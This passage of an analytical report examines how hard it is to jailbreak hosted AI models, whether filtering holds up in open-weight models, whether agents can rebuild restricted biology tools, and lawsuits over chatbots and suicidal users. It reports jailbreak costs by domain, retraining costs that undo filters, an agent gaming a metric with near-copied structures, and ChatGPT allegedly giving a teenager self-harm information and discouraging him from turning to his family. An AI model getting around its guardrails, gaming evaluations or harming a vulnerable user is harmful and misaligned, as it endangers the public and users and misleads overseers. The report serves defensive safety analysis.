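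Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for each domain. It assumes an attacker who screens combinations one at a time on eight requests each, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves universal. It also corrects for near-duplicates. The table lists these estimates beside the share of technical requests that each provider blocked before the model produced any answer, with no jailbreak in use.

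| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 3% |
| Biological | None found | 81% | None found | 97% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 3% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

The domain that looks weakest depends on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, the lowest of any domain. By the second estimate, cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok had universal jailbreaks. The models rank in the same order under both methods. The announcement also states that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain, which is wrong because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

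The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound, based on a search that found no jailbreaks. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. Someone drawing at random would then need more than 330 attempts on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,000. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the figure without any change in the guardrails. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, as many as about 300,000 of 100 million combinations could still work.

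The low figures for Grok and Gemini may overstate the effort a skilled attacker would need. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so someone with similar skill would need only one or two attempts on average.

Google and SpaceXAI had evidently concentrated their filters on biology. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that developers started with biology and that guardrails take about a year to mature. He added that the boundary between harmless and harmful requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where making a weapon has much in common with ordinary industry. SpaceXAI was evidently able to tighten its biology guardrail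 between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, as the number of universal jailbreaks in that domain fell from ten to zero. The numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

Blocking requests before the model answers only partly explains resistance to jailbreaks. Fable 5's provider blocked every request in all five domains at this stage. OpenAI blocked only about 3% of the technical chemistry requests and 6% of those about explosives, yet GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak in both domains, presumably because of its refusal training or checks on its answers. Grok had the opposite result in chemistry, where SpaceXAI blocked 39% of plain requests but universal jailbreaks were cheapest.

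### Later rankings and the developers' responses

FAR.AI planned to update its ranking as new models came out, and other testers have since covered some of them. In August, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. Gray Swan tested newer models in November. A single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The order is the same as in July, but the gap is much smaller. It may have shrunk because Google improved its guardrails or because the attacks were different. Gray Swan collects its attacks in paid competitions where people adjust their attempts to a model's responses. In the November competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant of the 24 models.

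A high rank does not mean that a company's products can withstand every attacker. In covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Those tests came before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators needed only one plan from each service, not a universal jailbreak.

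FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said nobody should read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

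Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks does not measure severity. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the instructions might not have worked. But it would be surprising if none of the 249 universal jailbreaks against Gemini produced anything useful to an attacker. Developers also disagree about severity. Gleave said that one company treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another replied to a similar report that the problem was "not on our roadmap". Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity scale in November, with criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft.

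### Whether the weakest model sets the level of protection

FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because an attacker whom one provider refuses can try another. Suppose four models are equally good at helping with an attack and cost $100, $300, $15,000 and $15,000 to jailbreak. An informed attacker pays $100. If the developers of the two models that are hardest to jailbreak make them ten times harder, the attacker still pays $100. If only the weakest model improves, the price rises to $300. It reaches $15,000 only after both weak models improve.

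An attacker who did not know which model was weakest would have to try several, and might give up or attract attention. FAR.AI acknowledges this, but its public ranking makes the search easier, even though it withheld details of the jailbreaks that worked. Providers can close suspicious accounts, but Gleave considers bans a weak defense because resellers offer cheap replacement accounts.

The main reply to FAR.AI's claim is that a model with weak guardrails may also give help that is less dangerous. An attacker wants the most useful model they can afford to break, which may not be the cheapest. In the example, if only the two strongest models can design a new kind of attack, an attacker with $1,000 cannot get that design, so the guardrails on those two models provide protection however poor the others are. The claim is true only when the model with the weakest guardrails is as good at the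 harmful task as the rest.

Most of the evidence on whether easily broken models are also capable comes from general tests. In July, F5 Labs found that the average performance of the leading companies' newest models fell between about 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. In the competition that Davies described, a model's ability likewise had little relation to its resistance to attack. A model that is easy to break may therefore be quite capable. But similar averages can hide large differences in one skill. Anthropic regards the model underlying Fable 5 as better than any other at exploiting software flaws, so breaking Grok would not give an attacker everything that breaking Fable would.

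A jailbreak may make a model's answers worse, as two of the jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4 did. Gleave cites conflicting research on this effect. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions, then jailbroke them and saw accuracy fall by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models. The Anthropic result is more relevant to the models FAR.AI tested, so poor answers are an unreliable form of protection.

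How much a model's reply helps an attacker depends on the harm. Someone who wants to build a simple bomb may get enough help from any of the four models, so the difficulty depends on the one with the weakest guardrails. For a sophisticated cyberattack, the guardrails on the most capable model matter more, at least until the others become as capable. In biology, where the possible damage is greatest, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. Even if all four became equally secure, attackers could still use models they can download.

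### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

If attackers choose the weakest model, improving the weakest guardrails protects the public more than improving the best ones. FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its ranking to raise the minimum level of protection. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date guardrails, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from its list of methods can reliably get practical help with the five kinds of harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not meet the standard.

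FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use and have described publicly. The standard recommends stacking classifiers, probes and monitors of the model's reasoning, and testing them against combinations of jailbreaks. No company would need a scientific breakthrough to meet the standard, but Anthropic and OpenAI took more than a year to reach their present level. Copying their defences may be faster than starting from nothing, but would probably still take longer than a few weeks.

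FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public procurement, so that agencies would refuse to buy from a developer whose model failed. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US government's purchasing power helped make its own framework the "de facto standard" around the world. A procurement condition could start sooner than a law that binds every developer, but a company could avoid it by giving up government customers. The condition would also have to cover the version sold to the public. Otherwise a developer could add guardrails only to the model it sells to government, and attackers could keep using the public one.

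Governments would also need to limit false positives, because a model that refused every request would otherwise pass. Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and sent it to a weaker model. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. A procurement rule could use both measures.

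The standard's greatest weakness is that it covers only attacks that do not adapt. FAR.AI excluded methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust the attack to its responses, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. Yet Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the strongest models within weeks. He also thinks people may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one could do great harm and would not count under the standard.

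Developers can also train their models on the listed methods, which would close known gaps but might leave a model no better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and models change, but deciding how much stronger the requirements should become is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to decide how guardrails should strengthen as models become more capable. A developer could keep passing an unchanged test while its models became able to do far more damage once someone got past their guardrails.

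## Models whose weights anyone can download

Every model in FAR.AI's ranking is hosted, so its developer can block a new jailbreak, close an attacker's account or, as Anthropic did in June, switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers when it publishes the weights. An attacker who lacks the resources to jailbreak a hosted model can download an open one instead, which makes open models an extreme case of FAR.AI's argument about the weakest model.

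### Which guardrails survive a download

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers and probes around it. The developer also loses the system prompt, usage records, account bans and vetting, because no request passes through its systems. The developer can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers, a problem the University of Oxford (2025) raised about future models that might help create biological weapons. A licence can still forbid harmful uses, but the developer can't see who is breaking it.

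Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it is included in the download, but users can train it away. *Deep Ignorance* reports that methods applied after the main training rarely withstand more than a few dozen steps of retraining meant to undo them, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. This includes "unlearning", which is meant to erase knowledge that a model already has. These methods probably fail because they mostly hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

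Developers can remove dangerous material before training so that the model doesn't learn it, instead of training the model to withhold it. Anthropic's researchers tried this with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced the model's accuracy above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful knowledge, while preserving its useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

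Filtering also resists retraining for much longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, restoring the missing knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in processor time, provided the attacker already had suitable texts and knew how to use them.

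A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* cites the example of a model with a search tool, which can look up what it never learned. Filtering therefore protects less when the model works as an agent with internet access, as more and more models do.

A newer technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users.

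### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public example of filtering against hacking comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with extensive further training.

During that training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in a general training dataset and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

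Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model had up to three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. The table includes two other open models as well, with scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

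| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Most of the new hacking skill must have come from something Moonshot left in.

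K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits probably comes from learning ordinary programming. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a program uses memory, and testing ideas until one works, as a good programmer does when fixing a bug. If Moonshot had removed everything that teaches those skills, the model would have been much worse at coding, which is one of its main selling points.

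Filtering for cybersecurity might work better if a developer did it from the beginning of training. Moonshot removed material only from the later stages, so the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The test was also fairly easy for both versions, and a harder one might have shown a clearer difference between them.

It also does not show how long the reduction would last. Anyone with the weights can train the model on security material again. The model's size offers some protection. Even at four bits each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 high-end H100 processors, and retraining needs several times as much. A teenager probably couldn't rent that much equipment, though a criminal group could.

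Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released version, so the removal kept the best open score on this test at 85.7% instead of letting it rise to 90.5%. The benefit is real but small, and it lasts only until another developer releases a stronger open model without taking the same care.

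Data removal matters more for Kimi because its predecessor had little else to stop an attacker. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance when the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Filtered protein models and the cost of retraining them

Biology ought to suit filtering better than hacking does, because facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from the rest of the subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in October 2026 with protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein's function. Developers usually publish the weights, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering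 in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering to justify publication. The makers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded the genetic data of many viruses from training.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the established ESM-2 design from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on a collection without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed other proteins that closely resembled viral ones. Training both kinds let the researchers measure exactly what the models lost through filtering, which is impossible when a developer publishes only a filtered model.

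The filter selectively limited what the models learned about viruses. One test scored the models' predictions about mutations against laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. Scores on all other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models, mainly because they would otherwise have learned more about viruses.

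The filter's effect varied widely between viruses, though. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the performance loss in the largest model. The filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would give a misleading impression of what the filter prevents.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of this retraining, with processor time rented at $4 an hour. The figures for the smaller models use the researchers' conversion from computation to dollars.

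| Model size (weights) | Cost to restore prediction of hidden amino acids | Cost to restore prediction of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

A cost of eighty dollars would not deter anyone capable of using such a model. The first column may overstate the obstacle, because it covers a broad group, mostly viruses that infect bacteria. For the model with 650 million weights, restoring performance on the pathogens of most concern took about a third as much computation as restoring it on the broad group. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one way of undoing the filter, and they think cheaper ones may exist.

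However, the figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. This matters little for proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but it could matter more in other fields. The cost also rises with the size of the model, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. It might well rise faster, as it did between 150 million and 650 million weights, but a well-funded group could pay many times that amount.

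These results don't measure how dangerous the models are. Predicting viral mutations more accurately is very different from making a virus, and nobody yet has a reliable way to convert one into the other. The finding about durability still stands, because someone with the data could cheaply remove whatever protection the filter gave. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

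Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they filtered only some virus families out of the training data, the models became worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. A model apparently has to be trained on a family's proteins to become proficient with them. Withholding the data would therefore work if nobody else could supply it, but it is too late to ensure that for most known viruses.

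### Whether coding agents can rebuild restricted tools

A developer who distrusts filtering can keep the weights and code private and publish only a paper describing the tool. *ReproBAIT*, which AISI carried out with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a coding agent could rebuild the tool from such a paper. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that if an agent can do this, restricting access to the original may achieve little.

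*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild three tools. One designs molecules, and its code has never been public. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence for a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein structures. Each agent had 12 hours on one mid-range processor, no internet connection, the original training data, and either the tool's full paper or only its abstract. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one chosen function. The table shows the best of three attempts with the full paper.

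| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Average cost per attempt, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool | 101% | 100% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | 112.5% | 97.7% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 60% | 0% | $31 |

The agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it trained specifically for the measure the researchers would use to judge it, whereas the original developers had wider aims. The molecular design test was also easy, since it checked only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful.

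No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. Opus 5 reached 60% with structures that almost entirely lacked one of the basic folds found in natural proteins. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 100% in some attempts by returning near copies of known structures, which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to invent new ones. The 12-hour limit may explain part of the failure, because the developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for that long.

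Memory may have helped the agents with ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. Another model, acting as judge, found signs that the agent was recalling the original in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the molecular design tool. The agents also did not have to collect training data, which could be the hardest part for a truly restricted tool.

In the study, guardrails on hosted models had a small success when Claude Fable 5 refused the task. But Kimi K3, whose weights are public, accepted it and came close to the original ProteinMPNN. A provider can make its own model refuse such work, but a user can then give the job to a model that no provider controls. Keeping the code private now seems a weak protection for simple tools. Complex tools are safer for now, although Muthupandiyan and colleagues expect agents to improve without being specially trained for this work.

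### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of guardrails on hosted models depends on how long open models take to match their abilities. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first estimate of this lag for cybersecurity. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. It performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. That put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

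Later estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a combined score from the research group Epoch AI and finds a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

The newest estimates of the lag, from 3 December, are shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days each open model's weights came out after the first public closed model with an equal or higher score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind. The index covers many subjects, so a model with a short lag on it can be further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure but trailed the leading American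 models by a wide margin on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

The general lag shows no clear sign of closing. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, was only 71 days behind when it was released, and most flagship open models since then have been two to six months behind. Raschka compares only public models, and the leading companies have usually had stronger unreleased models for some time.

The lag between hosted and open models limits how long a hosted model's guardrail can protect the public from a determined attacker. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to write a new kind of exploit on 1 January, and open models trail by five months. An attacker has to get past the guardrail until 1 June, when they can download an open model with the same ability. Making the hosted model ten times harder to jailbreak would make the guardrail more likely to hold until June, but it would not delay the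 date when open models catch up.

This period can be short. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 launched, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. The comparison probably favors the open model, because Fable 5's classifiers send some requests to an older model, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a related index scored Fable 5 with those substitutions included. Without its guardrails, Fable 5 may be more capable than its score suggests, particularly at hacking.

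Guardrails on closed models remain useful after an open model catches up, because by then the closed developers have newer models with new abilities to restrict. At any given time, these guardrails can keep attackers only from using abilities that the best closed models have and the best open ones don't. Running a very large open model also takes money and skill, so many careless or impulsive users will stay with a chatbot that has filters. A guardrail meant to protect the user, rather than the user's victims, still serves its purpose when somebody else publishes a model.

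A few months can be enough for defenders to repair the most important software if they get access to a model first, as the members of Anthropic's Glasswing programme did, but it is much too short to build a vaccine industry or replace a hospital's computers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap in cybersecurity leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack, and adds that open models are also much cheaper to run.

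### The case for open weights and the proposals to limit them

Supporters of open weights do not usually deny that people can misuse them, but argue that the benefits outweigh the harms and that hosted models cannot provide those benefits. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them.

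Open weights also allow more scrutiny. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, retrain it and publish the results, but with a hosted model they depend on what the provider allows. This is why much of what is known about how durable guardrails are comes from open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that if only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide who may use them and for what. Their customers can also lose access through no choice of their own, as the June order showed when one letter to one company removed Fable 5 from customers around the world. Nobody can take away a model that people have already downloaded, which worries governments but makes open models dependable for a hospital or a small country.

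The strongest security argument for open models is that they help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Defenders who use an open model also avoid a hosted model's classifiers, which may wrongly block them when they need to analyse an attack.

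Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, considers this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each view is true of some defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, but most of the organisations that criminals attack do not. Whether open models help defence overall therefore depends on whether companies like Hugging Face pass the benefits on, for instance by fixing software that hospitals use. The argument that open models help defence is much weaker in biology, because human immune systems can't be updated overnight as software can.

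Papadatos's own position is that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". This could mean several things in practice.

The simplest option is a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not cover the best open models, which are Chinese and, by Raschka's measure, about three months ahead of the best American one. Attackers could still use those models, while American researchers and companies would lose a domestic source of open models. A ban would achieve more if China joined it.

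Moonshot's approach is to release a model only if it is less capable than closed models that have been public for some time. This gives defenders a head start and needs no treaty, but it doesn't limit how dangerous a released model can be. If closed models become able to design a pathogen, the rule would allow the release of an open model with the same ability a few months later. The approach also depends on every major open developer following the same rule.

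Maier suggests asking other developers to report, as Moonshot did, a model's score before and after the removal of dangerous data. This would take little effort and would expose filters that do almost nothing. The protein study suggests adding a second figure, the cost of restoring the lost ability by retraining. A developer who claimed that filtering made an open release safe would then have to say whether it was still safe if someone spent $80 on retraining the model.

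Restricting specialised biological models and data may be more practical than restricting general-purpose models. Fewer people need the specialised models and data, and most of those people work for institutions that can vouch for them. A developer could vet users before giving them access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their riskier functions. The restrictions would have to cover new data on dangerous pathogens as well as the models, since AI agents can already rebuild some simpler tools when they have the data.

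## Chatbots and users in distress

Some guardrails protect users from harming themselves. A teenager who confides in a chatbot usually chooses a popular hosted one, so the provider can see the whole conversation and intervene at any point. Dozens of lawsuits now accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene for users who died by suicide or were harmed in other ways.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was writing to it about his anxiety, and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

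In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information he could use to harm himself and discouraged him from turning to his family. They blame OpenAI's decisions. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse requests about self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead.

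OpenAI describes its policy differently. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the company published the day the Raines sued, says that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a developer can tell a model both to withhold dangerous information and to keep talking. The Raines argue that these aims conflict, because a model that must never leave the conversation has many more chances to give a harmful answer.

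The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's classifiers flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it did block requests for copyrighted text. If this is right, the main failure was in responding to the danger rather than detecting it, because nobody had arranged for the flags to trigger any action.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reported.

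Whatever a court decides, the argument from the terms of use seems weak on safety grounds, because a written rule is unlikely to deter a teenager in a crisis. The argument about causation is more serious, because the Raines have to show that their son would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, which is hard to prove about any suicide.

### Where the suits stand

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 similar suits, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until the courts assigned a trial judge (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told that trial judge, Ethan Schulman, to expect 50 suits or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of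 lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability and need only prove that a defect in its design caused the harm, not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the families would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned its design, but that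 ruling does not bind a California court.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. Their evidence includes the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and guardrails that users can easily get around. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

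A state that sues a company over misleading claims does not have to prove what caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. But the company could respond by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

### Why filters miss harm that builds up

Guardrails against weapons and hacking are designed to stop an adversary who disguises a request to get something forbidden. A user in distress is usually not trying to get around the guardrails. They may want comfort and dangerous information in the same evening, and they are the person at risk, so the provider can't treat them as an adversary to be kept out.

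A filter that checks each message alone can also miss warning signs that depend on earlier messages. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they don't want to be alive, and three weeks later asks how to find a new home for their dog. The filter will pass the second message as a question about pets, but a friend who remembered the first would be alarmed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges this problem, including when the earlier signs appeared in a separate chat.

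The alleged figures in the Raine case show how much a filter can miss when it scores each message separately. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 were flagged with more than 50% confidence and only 23 with more than 90%. A filter with a 90% threshold would not have acted on 94% of them. One image that Adam sent on the day he died reportedly scored 0%. A weekly count would have given a clearer sign of serious trouble than most of the individual scores, because flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

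Long conversations can also make the model's safety training less effective. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its guardrails work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer it should have withheld. The company did not explain why. One likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long, intimate conversation can outweigh what the model learned from mostly short training examples.

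Tests that use single prompts can miss failures that occur in longer conversations. According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's test for self-harm instructions with single prompts, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations of several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the perfect score was poor evidence of how the model would respond to someone who talked to it for hours a day.

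Heavy use would be risky even if the guardrails did not weaken. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in every 1,000 messages from a distressed user, and that the replies are independent. Someone who sends 100 messages a day for 30 days has a 95% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

### How many users, and how often the model meets its standard

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users are affected. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress,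 and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count.

OpenAI had just updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It tested the update on deliberately difficult conversations in three areas, and an automated grader checked whether each reply met the company's written standard. Separately, clinicians compared the updated model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Met the standard: GPT-5 before update | Met the standard: GPT-5 after update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
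|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It chose hard cases for all these tests, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users in general. But if even 1% of the 1.2 million received a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

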